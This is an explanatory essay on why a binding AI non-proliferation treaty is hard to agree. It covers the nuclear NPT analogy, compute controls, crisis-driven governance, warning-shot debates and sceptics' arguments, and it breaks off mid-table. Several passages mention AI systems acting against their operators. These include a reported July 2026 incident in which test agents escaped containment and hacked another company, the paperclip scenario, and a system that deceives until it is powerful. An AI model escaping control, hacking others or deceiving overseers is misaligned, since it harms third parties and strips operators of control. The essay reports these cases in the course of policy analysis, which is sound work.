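# Why an international AI non-proliferation treaty is hard to build while catastrophic risks remain theoretical

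## What an AI non-proliferation treaty would be

An AI non-proliferation treaty would be a binding agreement between states to limit who may build or obtain AI systems above a set level of danger. No such treaty exists. Its advocates want to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems. People could cause such harm, for instance by using a model to design a pathogen. It could also come from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. No AI system has yet caused mass death, but the danger is not purely hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped containment and hacked another company.

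Four views dominate the dispute over why states have not agreed on a treaty. Some observers think governments accept such limits only after a disaster has frightened them, and so expect no treaty before a crisis. Critics of the whole project consider extinction scenarios too speculative to base a treaty on, and want governments to deal with the damage AI already does. Strategists who see AI as a great-power contest hold that neither the United States nor China can stop while the other continues. Advocates of an early treaty answer that states must agree before a catastrophe, because the first one may leave nobody able to respond.

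All four camps argue with one precedent in mind, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

### The nuclear bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, divides states into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that met that test were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

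The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states make them. The rest promise not to make or acquire them, and they open all the nuclear material in their civilian programmes to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks that nobody diverts it to bombs. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy. Every party must facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for it, and has the right to take part. Every party also promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race.

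The terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favor the states with nuclear weapons. Only the states without them must accept inspection. The disarmament clause requires parties to negotiate but sets no deadline, and any nuclear-weapon state in the treaty can block an amendment. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Even so, about 190 states have joined, and the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

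Three scholars, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, sketched what an AI version might look like. They call it "NPT+". A small club of powers would keep the technology and try to stop it spreading, the members would settle norms for its use among themselves, and the countries left out would receive compensation. Part of that compensation could be access through an API, an interface by which users send requests to a model without ever holding a copy of it. Set against the nuclear original, the parts would line up roughly like this:

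| Part of the bargain | In the NPT | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs to the club | States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 | States whose developers already build frontier AI, chiefly the United States and China |
| What the club promises | No transfer of weapons and no help in making them | No transfer of dangerous models, or of the chips and methods for training them |
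| What the others give up | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons | Training or acquiring models above an agreed level |
| Inspection | IAEA checks on nuclear material | Checks on chips, data centres and large training runs |
| Reward for the others | Civilian nuclear technology | Use of advanced AI through hosted services |
| Restraint by the club | Good-faith talks on disarmament | Talks on limits to the leaders' own systems |

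### Where the fit fails

The governments that signed the NPT owned the weapons they were bargaining over, whereas frontier AI is built by companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues see an opportunity in this, since a company has to obey the law wherever it does business, and even a country far behind in technology can fine a firm like Google billions of dollars. States, by contrast, are notorious for breaking their treaties. But the scholars doubt that the opportunity will last, because governments may try to catch up once they notice how far ahead the firms are. They therefore consider it dangerous and perhaps naive to design a regime on the assumption that states will stay out of AI development.

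Copying is a harder problem. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state that gives some away has less left, but a trained model is a file that can be shared without giving up the original. In 2024 the computing power to train a frontier model cost on the order of $100 million, while each use of the finished model could cost a few cents, so far more people could run a stolen model than could have made it. The algorithms and training data are also easy to copy, share and steal, and any attempt to regulate them in the United States runs into the constitutional protection of speech.

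Most proposals therefore aim at compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Chips are physical objects, and very few firms can make the best ones. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, produces the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Emery-Xu and colleagues think AI's physical infrastructure may be easier to regulate than that of nuclear weapons.

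Chips would be harder to control than uranium, though, because whole economies run on them. Few countries suffer if they cannot buy weapons-grade plutonium. If the chips that ordinary industry depends on turn out to be good enough for dangerous AI, a regime that restricts them will be difficult or impossible to set up. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given result every year, so a limit that keeps some capability out of reach today may not do so in a few years.

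A treaty would also have to define exactly what it prohibits. The drafters of the NPT could define nuclear-weapon states by whether they had exploded a device, and could focus inspections on a short list of materials. Nobody has agreed on a comparable line between safe and dangerous AI models, and the same techniques can be used for good or harm. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, used its AI to search for toxic molecules and had some 40,000 candidates within hours. These included known nerve agents such as VX and many compounds that the software predicted would be far deadlier.

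A limit on compute is the simplest substitute for a limit based on danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that inspectors could more easily enforce a flat ban on computing above a certain scale than sort permitted uses from forbidden ones. But a developer can to some extent train the same system on less hardware by taking longer, and the size of a training run is an indirect measure of what the model can do.

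### Three regimes, and no winner

Because of gaps like these, Emery-Xu and colleagues compared a copy of the NPT with two more ambitious designs rather than simply recommending it. They also described an outcome that would require no negotiation, in which one actor pulls so far ahead that it becomes the hegemon by default.

Non-proliferation is the form of agreement that requires the least of powerful states. They need not open their own laboratories, and tracking goods that cross borders is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a country. States are also less tempted to cheat, since the tenth state to acquire a nuclear weapon shifts the balance of power much less than the first did. The arrangement can begin without a treaty. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips on its own authority, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal group of 42 states, polices transfers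 of weapons and their components.

Non-proliferation needs constant upkeep. Excluded countries resent going without the technology, and firms in member countries want to sell it to them. When the Cold War ended, CoCom, the strict Western system of export controls, gave way to the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer from this that such a regime may take more effort to maintain as the risk of catastrophe recedes. A treaty against an AI catastrophe that has not happened would face that difficulty from its first day.

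Under mutual verification, which the article calls "Verifiable Limits", every party, including the great powers, would accept a ceiling on development and be able to check that the others comply. In the milder form, states would enforce the ceiling and perhaps let an outside body monitor them. In the stronger form, an international agency would have power over development itself, so nobody could carry out a very large training run without its permission. This design has an advantage over a rule about who may possess a system because it also covers dangers that arise while developers are still building one.

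The difficulty is the lack of a clear precedent. A review of arms control treaties since 1868 found no clear case in which major powers agreed to restrict the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which the review includes, binds major powers and has an intrusive inspection system, but those powers had other weapons to fall back on. The finding therefore applies to AI to the extent that governments come to regard AI as irreplaceable.

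An international monopoly would assign the most advanced AI work to one body and deny everyone else the means to do it. The idea comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, a US government plan to place all dangerous nuclear activity, down to the uranium mines, under an international authority. The report concluded that inspection alone could never give rival nations security, but the plan failed. For AI, the equivalent of the mines would be the supply of advanced chips. Because no state could carry out the most advanced training runs outside the monopoly, inspectors would no longer have to judge whether a given national run was permissible.

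Emery-Xu and colleagues think AI might suit such a scheme better than nuclear energy did, because large developers enjoy economies of scale and a shared project with a long enough lead could discourage rivals from trying. But the scheme would also concentrate power. A state, or the organisation itself, might seize control of the monopoly, and poorer countries would have good reason to distrust it.

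The paper rated non-proliferation the most feasible of the multilateral options but did not choose among them, because the choice depends on facts that nobody had in 2024. It depends largely on whether the danger levels off as AI advances. Once the nuclear powers could each survive a first strike and retaliate, extra warheads were worth little to them, which allowed the superpowers to agree to cut their arsenals. If AI developers learn to make their systems reliably do as intended, and gain little by departing from those methods, then limiting who has advanced AI might be enough. If each further advance instead brings more power at some further risk, those who have the technology will keep taking that risk, and a treaty that limits only their number will just delay a catastrophe.

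It is also unknown whether countries outside the club could enjoy the benefits of AI without possessing it, whether AI will produce weapons against which there is no defence, and whether technical checks on compliance will work. This is a form of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar of technology David Collingridge. Rules made early may miss the real risk, but if they are made late, the technology will already be in the hands of people less willing to obey them. The paper recommended working on measures useful under any of the regimes, such as ways of tracking advanced chips.

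### Terrorists and great powers

Discussions of an AI treaty often conflate two aims with very different prospects. One is to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, criminals and small hostile states. Major powers can support this out of self-interest, because no government wants an apocalyptic sect to have expert help with a nerve agent, and restricting others' access protects the major powers' lead. The bargaining would be about details and compensation.

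The major powers would be the hardest to limit. The IAEA's intrusive inspections fall mainly on regional powers, and the great powers have never submitted to anything as invasive. AI gives them another reason to refuse. Missiles are still useful after inspectors have counted them, but cyber weapons, which overlap with advanced AI, get nearly all their value from secrecy, so Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to resist an inventory of them. A government that believes it is winning a race also has much less interest in calling it off than one that is unsure of the outcome. The three scholars therefore suggest that limits would be easiest to agree on before any country pulls far ahead.

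A treaty against proliferation to terrorists, the easier kind, would help prevent AI-assisted bioweapons. It would do little about loss of control, which could begin in the best-equipped laboratory of the most advanced country, or about the competitive pressure on such laboratories to cut corners on safety.

### The legal position in December 2026

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, although private groups have drafted some that would, and the United States and China have held talks. The nearest existing instrument is a framework convention on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe (2024), a European human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature. Its parties must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, address the risks that private companies create, and consider whether certain uses call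 for a moratorium or a ban. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and states need not apply it where they are protecting their national security, so it leaves out most of what a non-proliferation treaty would cover. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council member states. According to the Council of Europe (2026), 21 parties had signed by 15 June 2026. Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, the Dutch government's log of changes in the convention's status, showed one ratification by the end of that month, by the European Union, which is not a member state. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up two bodies that cover only civilian uses of AI and cannot bind governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 expert members,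 assesses existing research on the technology's opportunities and risks, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss cooperation.

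## The view that only a crisis will produce a treaty

Years of warnings about frontier AI have so far produced panels, dialogues and a convention that leaves out national defence. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that better summits and clearer principles will not get governments much further, because the main players would lose more from binding rules than from inaction. In the paper's view, only a crisis is likely to change that, which might be a chain of AI failures that freezes financial markets, an autonomous weapon that provokes a deadly response, or a system that escapes human control.

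The four researchers do not think a crisis is desirable, and they take no position on what the rules should say. They discuss binding international governance of AI in general, and a non-proliferation treaty is only one form it could take.

### Four barriers

Competition between the United States and China has stalled talks on global rules, in the researchers' view. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them by domestic law, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would reveal how its developers train their models or expose the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Both countries want superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks, and each fears what would follow if the other got there first. The Chatham House paper puts private AI investment in the United States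 at $110 billion and expected Chinese investment in 2025 at $98 billion, up 48 per cent. Few others are pressing for limits. The EU has shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness, and Britain has sought American investment instead of introducing the AI regulation its government promised. Many developing countries want access to the technology more than they want restrictions on it.

International institutions are too weak to produce a treaty on their own. The UN cannot override its members, and because it works by consensus, its agreements risk being limited to what the most reluctant government will accept. The United States has withdrawn from several international bodies and agreements, including the World Health Organization. Other countries have not copied the EU's AI Act in the way EU officials hoped.

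The companies also have far more money than the bodies that supervise them. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate of $527 billion for the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, less than the major laboratories spend in a week. These comparisons overstate the problem in one way, since a regulator can inspect data centres without building them. But regulators also have too few specialists, too little computing power for their own tests, and no legal authority to make companies disclose training data and safety results.

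The last barrier is a lack of shared facts. Trust in media, government and science has fallen across democracies over two decades. Companies control most testing of their own models and have commercial reasons to withhold the results. Governments have little basis for a treaty unless they share some estimate of the danger, and they could not settle an accusation of cheating without common standards of evidence.

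The paper, which describes the position in March 2026, forecast that political attention to AI would grow within two years. Attention grew faster than that. Governments have begun to talk since OpenAI's disclosure in July, so the deadlock was less complete than the paper suggested, although no binding limit has followed.

### How a shock could open the way

The mechanism behind this view is what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible shock that draws attention to a problem and can open the way to new policy. The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that public concern about a problem, specialists' proposals for solving it and the political mood usually develop separately. When they come together, often because of a crisis or an election, they open a policy window in which advocates with a proposal ready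 can get it adopted. Thomas Birkland, whose 1998 article on focusing events the Chatham House paper cites, found that the effect depends on the kind of event and on the groups that mobilise around it, so a disaster that no organised group takes up may change little.

Wilkinson and colleagues break the process into steps. Someone must first persuade others that the event is a threat to everyone rather than an isolated failure. Leaders, regulators or technical experts then temporarily gain enough power to bypass the people who would normally block a decision. They need channels for acting on their decisions, such as existing laws, emergency procedures or international forums. A crisis can make these channels work faster but rarely creates them. Finally, enough governments and companies must still have an interest in keeping the new rules after the alarm has passed, or they will reverse them.

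A shock that hurt both the United States and China would give both stronger reasons to act. It could settle some factual disputes, and emergency powers could let governments demand information that companies now withhold. It would do least to fix weak institutions, which is why the paper emphasizes preparation so heavily. The opportunity also passes quickly, as attention shifts, old interests regroup or another crisis arrives.

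### Three earlier crises

The researchers test this account on three crises from other fields, which they selected partly because the responses differed so much.

The success story cited for this view is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. The crisis began with the collapse of the American market in subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, and wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value worldwide. Central banks and finance ministries in the United States and Europe coordinated emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments created the Financial Stability Board to monitor risks to the whole financial system. New rules followed, including the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and Basel III, an international framework that requires banks to hold more capital against losses. Banks that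 score above a set threshold for importance to the financial system now automatically face closer supervision and must hold extra capital. Poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say in the new arrangements.

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit roughly a third of the trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and cost the service £92 million. Worldwide losses were an estimated $8 billion. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web domain. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, and the outcry helped establish that hospitals should not be attacked. Yet no international body had the authority or the plans to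 act, and the attack produced hardly any international governance.

Official counts put COVID-19 deaths at more than 7 million, and estimates of all excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments still responded separately, with measures ranging from Sweden's voluntary ones to China's strict quarantines, and national interests dominated vaccine distribution. Researchers judged that the later Pandemic Agreement left critical commitments, including fair access to vaccines and lasting funding, either missing or non-binding.

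From these cases Wilkinson and colleagues derive four conditions for a crisis that leads to lasting rules:

| Condition | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major powers share the harm | Banks failed and credit froze in every major economy at once | Infections spread at random across the world | The harm was worldwide, but governments blamed one another |
| The causes are clear | Experts understood how the panic spread | Hackers had exploited a known software flaw | The origin of the virus remained in dispute |
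| Institutions already exist | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | A new British cyber agency, but no international body | A weakened WHO with no powers of enforcement |
| People recognise someone's authority | Financial officials had emergency powers | Technical experts had credibility | Expertise became a political issue |
| International result | New bodies and banking rules | Clearer norms, little else | Little that lasts |

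The four conditions are plausible, but three cases are too few to establish them, especially since the researchers derived the conditions from those same cases. Only the 2008 financial crisis meets all four, and it is a weak precedent for a treaty. Basel III is a set of standards that national authorities agree on and then write into their own rules, and the Financial Stability Board has no legal power over its members. Making banks safer also didn't require any country to give up a source of military strength. An AI crisis might therefore produce common safety standards without making the United States or China accept limits on what their laboratories build.

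### What governments would prepare

A crisis alone does not guarantee a quick agreement. Al-Sibai, in *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years*, quotes Eric Schmidt's observation that 18 years passed between the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and a treaty on nuclear tests. To save time, the Chatham House paper mainly recommends that governments draft treaties now and keep them ready. Negotiators would settle the scope and chief obligations in advance, and write the rest as modules that governments could adapt to the crisis. The model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. A full draft had existed for years before a deal became politically possible.

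To make drafting easier, the method would let governments postpone the hardest questions, which are about enforcement, sovereignty and who bears the costs. But those are the questions that divide the United States and China, and the two would then have to answer them in the middle of an emergency.

Other preparations would not need a treaty. Governments could agree on red lines, such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon, and on what each would do if someone crossed one. They could set up private channels like the hotline between Washington and Moscow that followed the Cuban missile crisis. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test frontier models, could be given a formal role in emergencies and form joint response teams. National laws could give ministers temporary powers to demand data or restrict an AI system's operation, but only under conditions defined in advance and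 with court supervision. Developers could build in ways to shut their systems down.

The researchers also want allies to investigate incidents together and announce the cause jointly, as Britain and the EU did in December 2024 when they attributed a cyber threat to Russia. This could prevent some of the confusion that followed COVID-19. It would help less if suspicion fell on China, which has little reason to accept Western institutes' findings.

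### Others who expect a disaster first

Some in the AI industry share this expectation. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (2026), reports that the head of a leading AI company, whom Stuart Russell did not name, told the University of California, Berkeley computer scientist that he thinks governments will not intervene until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive regards that as the best case because the alternative is a much larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. Russell himself said at a summit in New Delhi that only a disaster could jolt world leaders into acting, NDTV reported. But he urged an audience in Singapore not to "wait for Chernobyl," according to Computer Weekly.

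Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* gives only two options: change the incentives that discourage companies and states from accepting rules, or wait for a crisis that makes the need for rules plain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a milder position. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes him as saying that much stronger action would depend on better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and on enough detail to write rules that address it. Such evidence could come from a laboratory test, without a disaster.

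People can accept this diagnosis without waiting for a crisis to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein expects the deadlock in Washington to last for years. He wants the leading AI companies to adopt common tests and reporting rules themselves in the meantime, but admits that the plan is a long shot.

### Whether warning shots work

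A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to show the danger but small enough to recover from. If only a crisis can produce a treaty, a warning shot would be the least harmful way to get one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that one would do much good in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In early 2021, he had urged his allies to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

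Soares argued that a ban on the riskiest experiments should have been easy, because much of the money was public, only a few researchers cared about the work, and COVID-19 had just killed tens of millions of people. Governments nevertheless went on funding the experiments. He reasoned that a warning shot was therefore unlikely to stop the race to build more powerful AI, where the commercial interests are enormous by comparison and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

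Readers of the post objected that the pandemic was a single example. One listed cases in which governments had acted forcefully, sometimes before any harm occurred: the response to the September 11 attacks, the repair of computers before the year 2000, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons of mass destruction. Another reader, in Britain, had found pandemic policy easy to influence. Some doubted that Soares's allies had tried very hard. Congress had dropped $30 billion of funding for pandemic preparedness, which one reader attributed to the lack of a popular campaign. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any governments have solved, so even repeating their best performance would not be enough.

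Soares's example has since become a little less clear-cut. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the United States now seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research. But they saw almost no international coordination. WannaCry similarly led to domestic reform but little of the international agreement that a treaty requires.

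Soares and the Chatham House researchers would both expect a crisis like COVID-19 to achieve little, because the pandemic did not meet most of the four conditions. They disagree about how likely an AI crisis is to look more like the banking collapse.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, assesses several possible events that might lead to limits on AI. By its criteria, an event must come early enough, shock and surprise people, and be clearly traceable to AI. It must also turn people against further AI development rather than persuade them that they need more AI.

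A pandemic that began with AI-assisted work would shock people, but it might be impossible to prove that AI had played a part. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 or even the 1918 influenza came from. The company whose model had helped might have deleted the relevant conversations, or might prefer to hide them. Meanwhile, doctors would be using AI to look for treatments, which would give governments a reason to speed up AI development.

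Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, and people remember them when they disrupt daily life. In 2021 a ransomware attack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to suspend deliveries, which caused fuel shortages and panic buying across the southeastern United States. A 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was more sophisticated, but few people outside the security world remember it. According to the essay, the most likely result of such an attack is more demand for AI in cyber defence, although severe or continued disruption could eventually turn people against the technology.

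Such a shock could also deepen the rivalry that blocks a treaty. If a hostile state used AI to cripple a power grid, the victims would be angry at that state rather than at the technology. Military success would be even worse for restraint, because a government that saw AI win battles would want more of it. It might also classify what it had learned. The Chatham House conditions support the same conclusion, because in these crises one power gains from another's losses.

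People may not even agree that a warning shot has occurred. The writer Gwern Branwen called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" in a comment quoted in the discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Because nothing terrible has happened yet, people can see the same event as a warning or a minor bug. The July 2026 incident divided opinion this way. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that many people called it a warning shot, while *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* (Klonick, 2026) dismissed talk of an AI going rogue as self-serving hype that would lead regulators to the wrong remedies.

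The sceptics, like Chatham House, conclude that the response to a crisis depends on what people have prepared. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the invasion of Iraq. Some American officials had wanted to topple Iraq's government before September 11, and they used the attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq was largely unconnected with them. A minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in several governments already wanted one.

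The premise that anyone has to die first is open to dispute. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter *The Real AI*, argues that most comparisons with past disasters mislead, because politicians could usually wait for those disasters to happen without putting themselves at risk. An AI that might kill everyone would threaten them personally, and the post argues that once they understood this, they would treat it as seriously as a possible war. It also predicts that job losses and smaller incidents will build pressure for limits. One reader replied that most people change their beliefs in response to something visceral, and rarely because of an abstract forecast, but thought that a vivid fictional scenario might be enough.

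## The view that extinction scenarios are too speculative to build a treaty on

Drafting a treaty now for a future crisis makes sense only if the crisis is likely enough to prepare for, and many critics doubt that human extinction from AI is. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington security think tank CSIS, groups warnings about AI with the population bomb and peak oil, which people feared and then forgot. According to the commentary, nuclear weapons are the only technology that has ever posed an existential threat.

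Most critics are less dismissive and make four separate claims. One is that forecasts of extinction rest on too many assumptions to guide law. Another is that attention to extinction crowds out attention to the harms AI already causes, such as fraud, discrimination, surveillance and job loss. Critics also say that AI companies' warnings serve the companies' own interests, and that a non-proliferation regime would keep developing countries from getting the technology. Someone who thought extinction quite likely could still distrust the companies or find the regime unfair.

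### Forecasts as a basis for law

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the fullest version of the argument about forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count important technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal" because people stayed in control of them and took decades to reorganise work around them. They expect AI to follow the same course, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

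Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, the most speculative of the risks they examine. They call a risk speculative when its true level may be zero and research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed this kind of risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or it was not, and further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, more observation would do little to settle an analyst's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade.

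Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk may be zero mainly because of how organisations adopt technology. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes the order literally, acquires power to carry it out, and uses up the resources people need to live. This requires somebody to give the system power or fail to stop it from taking any. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system would first have to work reliably on less important tasks. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A deceptive system that behaved well until it had enough power to misbehave would be harder to catch. The two researchers regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to look for it.

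Skeptics also object to the arithmetic behind many calls for a treaty, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and favours the policy with the best total. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Nobody has comparable records or rules for AI extinction, so estimates of its probability are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. The size of the loss is also disputed. People who count all the future lives that extinction would prevent can make the loss so large that it outweighs everything else.

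Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Franzen (2026) reported that figure in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but was unmoved by it, and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. Benthall (2026) finds the danger itself badly defined in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He uses a standard formula, *R* = *H* × *E* × *V*, in which risk is the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. The exposure is clear enough, since it is every human life after some date, but the hazard is just "AI", a term too broad to help anyone decide what a treaty should prohibit.

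Earlier sceptics made similar points. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, wrote that AI's risks and their remedies are often evolutionary rather than revolutionary. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that unknowns multiply so quickly over time that nobody can usefully plan around distant forecasts. The record of such forecasts is more mixed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that he got the social effects mostly wrong, as he conceded. Treaty negotiators would need to know about both the technology and its social effects.

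Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on moral grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 did so for this reason.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think a treaty would make things worse, even if a government accepted all this and still wanted one as insurance. The knowledge to build capable models is already widespread, and any well-funded state can afford to train one, so enforcement would take unprecedented cooperation. If enforcement succeeded, a few companies would supply everyone. A flaw in one model would then expose every product built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the access that serious safety research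 requires. A society that had relied on keeping models scarce would also be poorly prepared if someone leaked one.

They recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. In phishing, for example, criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so filters, secure browsers and trained staff are better defences. Governments can reduce the risk of bioweapons by restricting access to dangerous materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They can also make sure that those defending against hackers have AI tools at least as good as the attackers'.

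Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepted much of their economic argument but thought that AI's dangers, which surprise even its developers, justify extraordinary measures. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens toolmakers instead of the criminals who misuse their tools, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Nuclear non-proliferation required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

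Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck in AI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the frontier. A modest regime would therefore delay the spread of new capabilities by a few months, and a government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They compare this with the US government's attempt to keep strong encryption from criminals. The government imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, but courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

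Some of this argument is overstated, because advanced chips are a rough counterpart to uranium. The argument is stronger for finished models, which are easy to copy.

The asteroid comparison also weakens their case. Astronomers could measure YR4's path years before any impact. If the only conclusive test of whether people can control a superintelligent system is to build one, the answer may come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and did not try to estimate the probabilities of other outcomes, but the case for a treaty concerns outcomes far from the median. They also see AI's risks as arising mainly in deployment, but the OpenAI incident of July 2026 happened during testing.

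They acknowledge that the two approaches conflict. Releasing open models promotes competition and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make an uncontrollable system widely available if it is not. They advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult, because nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it.

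Resilience also has a political problem, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Legislatures must fund it and many agencies must work together, which the US federal government is not known for doing well. Restricting a handful of companies is easier to order and more satisfying. Someone who doubts that states could agree on a treaty has some reason to doubt that they will fund resilience.

The two camps have moved closer on some practical measures. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), written with forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, favoured transparency from developers, independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), written after the July incident and others like it, presented that view as a middle ground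 between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. Audits and disclosure would also help a future treaty body, although neither would limit what a laboratory may build.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow very rich. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and urging people to discuss actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an article about how the public weighs large risks, disputes the editorial.

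Experiments can partly test whether concern about AI's existential risks displaces concern about its immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online surveys in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets differed in content but not in tone.

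Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later surveys also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The effects of the extinction headlines were as follows:

| What participants rated | First result | Result in the third survey |
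|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
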